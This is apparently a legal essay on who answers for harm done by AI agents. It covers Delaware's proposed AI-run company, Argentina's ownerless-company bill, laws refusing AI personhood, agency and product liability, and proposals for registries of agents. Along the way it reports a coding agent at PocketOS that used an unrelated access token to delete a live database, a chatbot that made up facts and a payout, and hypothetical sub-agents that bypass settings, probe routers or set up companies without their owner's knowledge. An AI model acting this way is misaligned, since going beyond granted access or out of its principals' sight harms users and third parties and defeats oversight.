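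The minimum would also make it more expensive to split a business into several companies. Carlton's ten companies needed hardly any money of their own, whereas ten AICs would have to hold $1 million in cash between them.

The draft does not define "sufficient capital", so a victim would face the same difficulty that the Baatzes had with the bar. It also gives no formula for the minimum. The Secretary of State would set it, and would also chair the committee that admits applicants to the sandbox. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay a yearly tax of $1,000, which has first priority in insolvency, ahead of anyone the company had injured. A high minimum would deter applicants and so reduce that revenue. LoPucki expected this sort of pressure to weaken company law, although a sandbox with few members gives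 the state little revenue to protect so far.

### When the member has to pay

Section 81-303 gives the member the usual limited liability and strengthens it. Skipping formalities would not by itself make the member liable. A victim also could not win solely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted. These are the main arguments a plaintiff would use to pierce the veil of an ordinary company.

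An underfunded AIC loses this extra protection, but to hold its member liable, the victim would still have to prove that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) more simply describes the failure to capitalize the company as an exception to the shield.

The draft has two exceptions that apply however well funded the company is. One covers a member who uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to include violations by someone who merely should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The other covers a member who lets the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's statement of purpose. If the statement covered only greeting cards, an owner who never looked at what the shop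 was selling might have to pay for the burnt house.

That gives owners a better incentive than *Bestfoods* does, because owners who look away can still be liable. But the exception applies only when the agent goes beyond the statement. If the statement covers heaters and the agent buys a faulty batch, the exception does not apply. The victim could then sue the member only for the member's own conduct, such as failing to test the agent properly, which the draft leaves to ordinary law.

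Section 81-103 deals with proving what software knew or intended. Courts would presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its training. They would also presume that the agent intended whatever an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. In the case of the agent that empties the company's account four seconds after a lawyer's email arrives, the claimant would not have to search the agent's log for a motive, because a prudent person would have foreseen that the payment would leave the claim unpaid.

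The presumption about knowledge could be very broad, because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen an old safety notice about a heater that no human shopkeeper would remember. But both presumptions count against the agent and the company, not the member, so they make it easier to win a judgment against the AIC without adding to the money available to pay it.

### A duty to add money that may undo the shield

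The draft's most important provision could be section 81-402, which has attracted little attention. It requires the member to contribute more money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member owes that money to the company, and the company's creditors can enforce the debt.

Suppose an AIC with $1 million causes a $10 million accident. Its liabilities now exceed its assets by $9 million, so it is no longer adequately capitalized. The member would have to put in more than $9 million to restore adequate capital, and the victims, as creditors, could insist that the member do so. Read literally, the capital requirement makes the member indirectly liable for the whole accident.

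Zeberkiewicz plainly did not intend that, since he told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC is "like any limited liability company" in protecting its owners. Section 81-303 also provides that a member does not owe the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court could reconcile this section with the duty to keep the company capitalized by deciding that the member must replace ordinary trading losses but need not pay for accidents. The member might also dissolve the company straight after an accident and argue that the duty had ended. *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection.

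The answer greatly affects safety. The table uses the earlier accident, where spending $300,000 a year on care lowers the probability of the accident by eight percentage points. It assumes strict liability and an AIC that holds $1 million, an invented figure.

| Does the duty cover accidents? | What the member owns besides the AIC | Most the victims can collect | Yearly saving from care | Is care worth paying for? |
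|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | $9 million | $1 million | $80,000 | No |
| Yes | Nothing | $1 million | $80,000 | No |
| Yes | $2 million | $3 million | $240,000 | No |
| Yes | $9 million | $10 million | $800,000 | Yes |

The second row is a serious possibility because the member can itself be a Delaware LLC. In the sandbox, the member has to be a company or other legal entity, since individuals cannot apply. Any human owner would therefore be at least one company away from the AIC and protected by ordinary limited liability. Victims who wanted to reach that human would have to pierce the member's veil, and they would face all the difficulties of the taxi case.

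Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized themselves. The draft does not expressly require the member to stay that way after admission, though the committee could make this a condition of admission. If the member goes bankrupt, it ceases to be the member, and the AIC dissolves because it no longer has one.

Section 81-407 bars an AIC from making a distribution, meaning a transfer of property to its member, if the AIC would be underfunded afterwards. A standing order to send everything above $1,000 to the parent each night would break this rule. The rule would not cover licence fees paid to a sister company, because the sister is not the member, but the law on voidable transfers would still apply.

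A member who receives an improper distribution has to return it only if the member knew it was improper. Since the agent may decide on distributions by itself, an owner who never asks where the money came from is in a stronger position than one who reads the accounts. The duty to top up does not depend on what the member knew, which is another reason its meaning matters.

### Counterparties get a notice, strangers do not

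Before an AIC deals with another business, it must tell that business who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that the state does not endorse the test, and when the test will end, and give contact details for complaints. If the other business goes ahead, it accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, will hear any dispute.

Only entities can be counterparties, so an AI-run shop like Luna's, which serves the public, would not qualify for the sandbox. A retailer that receives the notice can refuse to deal, demand a guarantee or ask for a better price. Its position is much like that of Easterbrook and Fischel's lenders, who charge for the risk they take.

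An AIC could still import heaters and sell them to that retailer. If a heater burns down a family's house, the family has never dealt with the AIC and had no notice to read. Applicants must describe the risks to such people in their applications, but approval depends on whether the applicant has a sufficient plan for "ensuring that a counterparty is protected from a test's failure." The Delaware General Assembly's draft requires no such plan for people who are not counterparties, and it does not require AICs to buy liability insurance.

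Each test could last up to 24 months and the sandbox 30. The act would expire three years after enactment unless lawmakers extended it. Participants would have to keep their records for two years after leaving. A dissolved AIC could publish a newspaper notice to bar most remaining claims not brought to court within three years. These periods, like the deadlines for undoing transfers, are too short for illnesses that develop slowly.

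Much of what officials learn would stay confidential. Records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies this exemption as a question about the plan's accountability. Officials could share the records with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but not with injured people, who would have to demand them from the company in a lawsuit. The public would get a final report after the last test.

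### Could an AIC own an ordinary company?

Under section 81-201, one AIC may not be the member of another. This prevents a simple chain of AICs and stops two of them from owning each other, as in Bayern's backup plan. But no clause stops an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC, and an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member of an AIC, so someone could put an LLC between two AICs and still comply with the letter of the rule.

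The committee would probably catch that, because it has to approve every AIC in the sandbox. It would be easier for the agent to have its AIC form an ordinary LLC, which needs no approval, and do the riskiest work there. The LLC would have no minimum capital, and the member's duty to add money applies only to the AIC. If the LLC caused a disaster, victims would have to get past its limited liability before they could reach even the AIC.

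Officials would have some grounds to intervene, because an AIC can act only within its statement of purpose and the sandbox administrator could dissolve one that went beyond its approved application. But somebody would first have to discover the subsidiary. A clause extending the capital rules to every entity an AIC controls would address the problem more reliably.

### Would the right companies join?

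Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law allows it, and that a legal identity would make their conduct visible and give victims "a defined target". They say a ban would fail and send the activity offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing Delaware's framework. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the draft, pointed out in June that Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use its stock trading platforms, and said nobody is clearly accountable when such agents' transactions go wrong.

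The point about a target is weaker than it sounds, because an owner who runs an agent without a company is already a target, with everything they own at stake, and an owner who forms an ordinary LLC creates one too. The better argument for the AIC is that it comes with duties an ordinary LLC lacks, such as minimum capital, a record of every action and a limit on payments to the owner.

But those duties are also a reason not to form one. An owner who wants to escape liability can get an ordinary LLC in a few days, name a human manager and let the software make the decisions. The sandbox would appeal mainly to firms that want official recognition or an exemption from some Delaware rule, and such firms tend to be more careful. Lawmakers should therefore be cautious about treating good test results as evidence that AI-run companies in general are safe. A similar problem arises with the fear that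 business will move offshore, since an owner who would leave to avoid the courts is unlikely to stay and meet a capital requirement.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous and insufficiently justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins asked why anyone would want an entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes AICs as arguably an entirely new challenge for companies that insure directors and officers, because an AI agent holds the job that such policies normally cover.

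On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents on safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The committee's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, referred to the plan's "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax.

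### Argentina's company without owners

Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" would instead make shareholders optional but require a human legal representative and a promoter, the person who sets up the company. The promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Stanciuc is therefore right that the plan still needs humans, but they would offer an injured stranger less protection than "unlimited liability" suggests.

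The promoter is liable for any amount, but only for debts that exist when the company is formed. Suppose the company owes $20,000 for computing on its first day. The promoter must pay if the company doesn't. A year later, the company's agent sells heaters that cause $2 million of damage. The guarantee doesn't cover that debt, so the victims would have to rely on the company's own money or show that the promoter was personally at fault. A new company has usually not hurt anyone yet, so the guarantee does little for strangers the company harms.

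A legal representative would solve the problem that the CFTC had with the Ooki DAO, because a claimant would know whom to serve with court papers. However, a representative can be a paid nominee, and victims could not collect damages from even a wealthy one unless the law also made representatives liable.

The absence of shareholders could help or hurt victims. With no owners to collect dividends, profits might build up inside the company, where victims can reach them. But the founder could still take most of the income as licence fees, as with Bayern's company. Victims would have no shareholder to pursue by piercing the veil, so they would need an argument like the one against Jason Glazier.

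Delaware's duty to keep the company funded is more useful here, even on the narrow reading, because it lasts as long as the company does. Argentina's bill would provide more certainty that a company can pay its debts on the first day, but less that it can pay them later.

### Laws that refuse to make AI a person

Idaho enacted a statute in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising the personhood of AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather. The lists extend beyond AI because lawmakers were also responding to campaigns to win legal rights for rivers, lakes and animals.

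Although these laws prevent an AI agent from ever being a legal person, a victim can still sue the human or company that used it. This answers a possible objection, based on Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument about a defined target, that a victim may be left with no defendant if nobody can sue the agent. Say an agent controls $5,000, its owner has $1 million, and the agent does $500,000 of damage. The victim would collect only $5,000 if the law treated the agent as a separate person that alone owed its debts, but can claim the full $500,000 from the owner if the agent is only the owner's tool. California's AB 316 supports treating the agent as a tool by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

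The objection has more force when the owner cannot be found, or when the victim has to prove negligence and nobody was careless. In those cases, a separate entity that was required to hold capital would at least give the victim something to collect. But an owner who was hiding seems unlikely to register one.

The bans protect victims from having an agent with a small account as their only debtor. They do not cover an ordinary LLC whose owner lets software make every decision, because the LLC is still a legal person in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. Even Delaware's AIC might be unaffected, because the company would be the legal person, although the draft does count the agent as a "person" for some purposes when it acts as manager.

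Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further. Besides denying AI systems personhood, it would bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and it would hold owners, users or developers responsible for harm the systems cause. That would rule out an Ohio version of the AIC. It would also affect Manfred, whose company, Aineko LLC, is registered in Ohio.

Justice Conder could probably comply without changing much, by being the manager on paper and letting Manfred run the business. To prevent that, Ohio would have to decide how much attention a human manager must pay, the question Bayern thought judges would struggle with. Ohio would also have to deal with companies from elsewhere. American courts usually apply the law of a company's home state to its management and its owners' liability, so an AIC from Delaware could sell heaters to an Ohio retailer and still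 claim Delaware's liability shield.

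## AI agents that create other agents: who answers under present law

Most people who use AI agents never form a company for them, so Delaware's liability shield and Ohio's ban on AI managers would make no difference to them. Suppose Elena, a baker who trades under her own name, tells her agent to cut her energy bills. The agent opens a payment account with the $2,000 she has allowed it and starts several sub-agents, each of which does part of the task. One signs a two-year contract for an energy monitoring service, at a total price of $3,600. Another controls the heating, and on a freezing night in January it turns off the heat in an unused storeroom. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins $60,000 of stock in the bookshop next door. (All these figures are invented.)

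Elena has no limited liability, so if she is responsible, the monitoring company and the bookseller can both claim against everything she owns. But she did not start the sub-agents and may not have known they existed.

### What the records show

Agents that start other agents are now ordinary commercial products. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give examples from three leading developers. Anthropic's Claude can form "agent teams" that work in parallel. Sub-agents in Google's Gemini CLI, a tool for programmers, can use other software without asking the user to confirm each step. OpenAI's toolkit lets customers choose how much human approval the agents need, including none.

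The systems used to connect and identify AI agents keep records, but mostly for technical purposes. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol is one for communication between agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent in an organisation an identity. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that such systems can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

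An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, illustrates the difference. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent had trouble with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent had technical permission because the token worked, but that doesn't mean anyone at PocketOS had agreed to the deletion.

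Payment companies are starting to record something closer to legal authority. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a system that ties each agent to a verified principal and to spending limits, according to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*. If Elena's agent had used this system, the monitoring company could have checked whose agent it was dealing with. But the sub-agent that controlled the heating made no payments, so a payment system would have no record of what it did.

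### Roman owners and their enslaved managers

Roman law also had to deal with agents who could not be sued. Enslaved people ran many businesses, although they could not own property or be defendants in an ordinary lawsuit. An owner could let an enslaved man trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which legally still belonged to the owner. Anyone with a claim from the man's dealings sued the owner, and how much they could recover depended on what the owner had authorised.

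| Roman action | When it applied | What the owner owed | Elena's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Actio quod iussu* | The owner had ordered the deal | The full debt | $3,600 |
| *Actio institoria* | The owner had appointed the man to manage a business, and the deal was part of that business | The full debt | $3,600 |
| *Actio de peculio* | The owner had only let him trade with a fund | Up to the value of the fund | $2,000 |
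| Noxal action | He had committed a wrong, such as damaging property | The damages, or surrender of the wrongdoer | $60,000, or the sub-agent |

The Romans anticipated that owners might abuse the system. Money that an owner withdrew from the fund in bad faith still counted as part of it. An owner could limit a manager's authority only by posting a clear notice where customers would see it. An owner who knew about a wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full and could not hand over the wrongdoer instead.

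Under Roman law, an enslaved manager's fund could include other enslaved people, called *vicarii*, who acted as sub-agents and might have smaller funds of their own. Someone who traded with a *vicarius* could generally claim only up to the value of the smaller fund, unless the owner had authorised more. This divided one owner's wealth into small pools, as Carlton's ten taxi companies did.

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang treat it as a precedent for making humans answer for actors with no legal standing, to an extent that depends on what the humans authorised. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium", a fund that would pay an artificial agent's debts and protect its owner from ruin. This could work well for the monitoring company, which could check the fund before signing. The bookseller had no chance to check it,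 and a fund of $2,000 would cover a thirtieth of the damage.

The comparison fails most clearly for noxal surrender. Handing over an enslaved person cost a Roman owner a good deal, and the victim received someone whose labour or sale was worth money. Elena could hand over the sub-agent and start an identical one a minute later, and the bookseller would gain nothing. An enslaved manager was also a human being who could fear punishment and might hope to buy his freedom with the fund, so, unlike an AI agent, he had his own reasons to avoid losses.

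### Is Elena bound by the contract?

Elena is probably bound by the terms, even though she never saw them. Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, as worded on the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* page.

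Section 14 establishes that there can be a contract, but not that the contract is Elena's. Under section 9, an electronic signature is attributed to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the official comments treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it. A court would probably treat a program started by her program the same way. Section 10 lets a human who makes an error while dealing with a company's program cancel the transaction in some circumstances, but Elena's own program made the mistake, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

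Suppose Elena had told her agent to sign nothing above $1,000. A human agent who ignored that instruction would have had no actual authority, but could still have bound her through apparent authority if the other side reasonably believed the agent was authorized because of something she had said or done. The agent's own assurances are not enough. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) predicts that courts will consider representations, disclaimers and industry standards. A spending limit that the monitoring company could see would help Elena, much as the notice on the shop helped a Roman owner, but a private instruction to her agent would not. She could also ratify the contract (approve it afterwards) by continuing to use the service once she knew about the contract.

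Courts would have to apply these rules by analogy. The usual definition of agency, which Desai (2026) quotes in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, requires one "person" to agree that another "person" may act for them. Software is not a legal person and cannot legally agree to anything.

### A chatbot's advice and a chatbot's promise

The best-known case about a program's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada did not allow this and refused a refund. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. It understood Air Canada to be suggesting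 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", in a passage that Low (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, and said that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

A Chinese court seems to have reached the opposite result. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, according to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000*. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, the court reasoned that an AI cannot act as an agent or representative, so its promise did not express the provider's intention.

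The two cases conflict less than they appear to. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its site to answer customers' questions about flights, and Moffatt had good reason to rely on the answer. Nobody had set up the Chinese system to offer compensation, and an American court could reject Liang's claim too, because no reasonable person would think the developer had authorised such an offer. In June 2026, a German court used reasoning closer to that in *Moffatt* when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's description of the summaries as "above all an expression of Google’s business activities".

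These cases are most useful when a business uses a program to speak to the public under the business's name. They offer little guidance on a sub-agent that gives no name and harms someone without speaking to them.

### Who pays for the bookshop's stock?

If Elena had employed a caretaker who carelessly turned off the heat, she would be vicariously liable to the bookseller. That liability depends on a wrong by the employee. A program owes nobody a legal duty, so it cannot commit a tort, and strictly speaking there is no wrong for Elena to answer for. A court could ask instead whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent, but that would extend the doctrine.

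The rule on human subagents has the same limit. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, an agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent for part of the work. The agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also an agent of the principal. Suppose Elena hires an energy consultant, who engages a heating engineer with her permission. If the engineer makes an expensive mistake, Elena can claim against both the consultant and the engineer.

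When one AI agent starts another, Elena has no consultant to claim against. The rule's requirement of authority is still a useful guide, and Kolt asks whether an AI agent may delegate at all. If Elena chose a product that openly uses sub-agents and left that feature on, a court could reasonably infer that she had agreed to the delegation. That would be harder to infer if she had switched the feature off and the agent had bypassed the setting.

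Agency law works better if the company that provides the software, rather than the software itself, is treated as the agent. Stanford Law School suggests that the customer may be the provider's principal, which would make the provider answerable under ordinary rules. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California accepted a related argument when it let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. Providers can try to avoid this role in their terms of service, but those terms would not bind the bookseller.

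### Negligence and California's AB 316

Ordinary negligence concerns what Elena herself did, so it doesn't require an AI agent to be a person. The bookseller would ask whether she chose a suitable product, set a minimum temperature and read its warnings. If the product offered a frost setting and she ignored it, the claim is strong. If she used a well-regarded product as its maker recommended, she may have done nothing wrong, in which case she would owe nothing.

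She might argue that nobody could have predicted what the sub-agent would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* replies that, under the law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. Burst pipes are a familiar result of turning off the heat in a frost, whoever or whatever turns it off. Her argument would be more persuasive if the sub-agent had caused harm unrelated to heating.

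In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, codified at Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and they may also blame other people, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

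AB 316 therefore prevents Elena from arguing that the sub-agent did it, but the bookseller still has to prove that she was careless. Courts may also find it difficult to separate the banned defence from the permitted ones, because "the agent acted by itself" and "I could not have foreseen what the agent would do" can describe the same facts.

### Claims against the developer

The bookseller could also claim that the agent was a defective product. Under American product liability law, a maker can sometimes be liable without proof of carelessness, but the law developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about when software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. Even if the agent is a product, the bookseller must show a defect, such as the lack of any safeguard against freezing, and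 many states would also require evidence that a safer design was practical.

The European Union has settled part of the question of who answers for an agent. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, as Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* explains. The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by defects. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release, so a developer can't assume it will escape liability because the agent later changed. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

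The bookseller would still get nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for business. If the water had run into a neighbour's flat and ruined her furniture, she could claim. The bookseller would have to rely on national negligence law, as would anyone suing Elena, because the directive makes manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers liable, but not ordinary users.

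American officials also prefer lawsuits to new rules, at least for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to use liability to keep AI safe, while experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents and Congress is drafting bills. One test began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards. That claim concerns the developer's own conduct, so it doesn't depend on whether software can commit a wrong.

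### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the most important American ruling so far on an AI agent's acts, a trial judge in March 2026 blocked an assistant made by Perplexity, an AI company, from Amazon's site. The assistant is part of Perplexity's Comet browser and can navigate websites for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

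On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that "whoever" means a person. It held that the assistant is a tool, however advanced, so the user, not the assistant, accessed Amazon. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this "the right conclusion, as both a legal and technical matter". The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

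By this reasoning, Elena would be the one who turned off the heat in the burst pipe example. But the court interpreted one statute and wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Ropes & Gray notes that the result might differ if an agent contacted another company's computers directly from its developer's servers, as many sub-agents do. Under the ruling, website owners can also still sue for breach of their terms of service.

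Treating the user as the actor can leave nobody responsible if the law requires intent. If Elena's sub-agent had broken into a utility's computers to find a cheaper tariff, the access might legally be hers, but she would not have intended it. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar gap in copyright law. A user asks a program they call CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it starts several ScraperBots that copy huge amounts of protected material. None of these programs can be sued. The user can say that the request was general and that they neither knew about the copying nor could supervise it, while the developer can say that the product has many lawful uses.

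Mukherjee and Chang see this as a structural gap in the law, and it may be one for wrongs that depend on knowledge or a deliberate act. The gap is smaller for accidental damage such as burst pipes, because carelessness in setting up the agent is enough for liability.

### Several developers, or none that anyone can find

Elena's agent may combine one company's model, a second company's agent software and a third company's connection to the thermostat. AB 316 allows each company to blame the others. Suppose a jury finds Elena 30% responsible, the agent's developer 30%, and the maker of the thermostat connection, which has no money, 40%. If each defendant owes only its own share, the bookseller collects $36,000 of the $60,000. If the defendants are jointly liable, the bookseller can collect all of it from Elena or the developer. American states differ on which rule applies. California keeps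 joint liability for economic losses such as ruined stock, and the European directive imposes it on manufacturers who are liable for the same damage.

It is harder to hold a developer responsible for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Strangers may have modified the model since its release, and there may be no central log of what happened. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) add in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that contributors around the world may have written an agent's code. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a paid product can be liable for its defects. None of this protects Elena. The water came through her wall, so the bookseller knows to start with her. But if a sub-agent does damage online, the victim may have no developer or user to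 pursue.

The user may also die while the agent keeps running. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its servers and harms someone years after its owner's death. If Elena had died the week after the flood, the bookseller could claim against her estate. If the flood happened five years after her death, her heirs would probably have spent the estate, and it would be hard to call them careless about a program they had never heard of.

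Leibo and colleagues compare this agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when the owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly take an agent's operating funds and "arrest" its software. Taking the funds would help if the agent had money in an account the court could reach. Selling the software would raise little if identical copies were free, a weakness it shares with noxal surrender.

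*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) would give an untraceable agent running on a large cloud service to the first person who gains access to it and takes custody. People would have good reason to claim a profitable agent but much less reason to claim one that had just caused damage, and Fagan suggests that bounties may be needed for harmful agents.

### Orphan AI

Fagan also considers an agent whose creator is still in business but unaware of what the agent has set up. In his hypothetical, Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI, a program that searches a patent database for missing inventions that could link existing ones. Orphan AI suggests these to Parent's employees, who apply for the patents, and it sells licences. Parent also tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI finds several inventions that nobody has tried to patent and starts a new tool to exploit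 them. It then sets up a separate company, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical diagnostic software based on the inventions and keeps the money.

Fagan thinks that before Orphan, Inc. exists, it makes no difference whether the law calls Orphan AI a tool or an agent. Parent would be responsible either for using the tool or for the agent's authorised work. He doubts that Orphan, Inc. could exist under present law, since a corporation needs human directors and an LLC with no members may last only 90 days. If lawmakers allowed such companies, the new company would break Parent's chain of control, perhaps in a way that responsible programming could not have prevented. Parent might then not be liable for negligence, so Fagan suggests that courts could hold it strictly liable.

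Fagan then asks who would own Orphan, Inc. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent started without human instructions. Fagan prefers accession, the old rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, so the owner of a cow also owns her calf. He argues that Orphan, Inc. depends entirely on Parent's creation, so Parent should own it and its profits.

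Accession would help a tax authority more than an injured patient. Suppose the diagnostic software misses a tumour, and Orphan, Inc. cannot pay the damages. If Parent owns the company, limited liability protects Parent as a shareholder. The patient would need either Fagan's strict liability rule or a court willing to pierce the corporate veil. Parent could fairly answer a veil-piercing claim by saying that it had never abused a company it did not know about. Without strict liability, Parent would receive Orphan, Inc.'s profits but risk losing only the company itself.

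## Rules for making principals answerable, compared on one example

Fagan's rule would make Parent strictly liable for any harm Orphan, Inc. causes. Other proposals would make the person behind an agent easier to find, or put more money behind the agent before it causes harm. The comparison below uses an invented example.

Daniel is worth $50 million and runs 200 online shops, each managed by a copy of the same AI agent. Each shop has its own company, which holds $100,000 of his $50 million. Each shop has a 2% chance a year of selling faulty heaters that cause $8 million of fire damage. For $40,000 a year per shop, Daniel could pay someone to check the agent's suppliers, which would cut the chance to 1%. The checks would prevent $80,000 of expected harm a year, so they are worth having. But on average they save Daniel only 1% of what a fire would cost him, so he gains from them only if he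 stands to lose more than $4 million. At present he would lose only the $100,000 in one company, so the checks would save him an average of $1,000 a year.

### Which agent did it, and for whom?

Victims have to connect the agent to Daniel before they can collect anything from him. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this link between an AI's act and a human "thin identity". They imagine someone in 2030 asking an assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell who was behind the agent that approved the route.

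"Thick identity" means knowing which AI instances pursue the same goals, so that the law can treat them as one agent. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because even careful people cannot supervise every decision an agent makes, so penalties will have to influence the agent directly. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and give her property to Betty, so the law has to punish both.

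Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. The owners would have to disclose their identities. A secret digital key would control the company's property, and the AI manager holding the key could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anyone dealing with one of these agents could check its permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Each signed act would be traceable to the company and its owners.

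This should work well for contracts and payments. It is less suited to accidents and break-ins, because under the proposal an act legally counts as the company's only if it carries the company's certificate. An agent that hacks a booking system has no reason to sign the break-in. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that act in public to use A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share the liability. But they point out that a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no chance to check credentials.

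*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three scholars, applies the idea to Argentina's bill. The bill would make an AI-run company put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents cause. But it has no registry of agents, no keys and no disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to tell which company's agent caused the harm.

### Would agents sort themselves into A-corps?

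Arbel and colleagues do not want officials to decide which AIs share goals. They expect agents to sort themselves, for the following reasons:

1. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, whatever its goal is.
2. If only A-corps can hold those resources, the agent with the key will guard it, because an agent with different goals could spend everything on its own projects.
3. The keyholder will therefore share broad powers only with agents that want the same things, and will give the rest narrow permissions.
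4. Some keyholders will choose badly. Their companies will run out of money and disappear, leaving the companies whose agents work towards the same goals.

The surviving companies would then respond to fines and damages as any business does, because losing money would make their goals harder to achieve.

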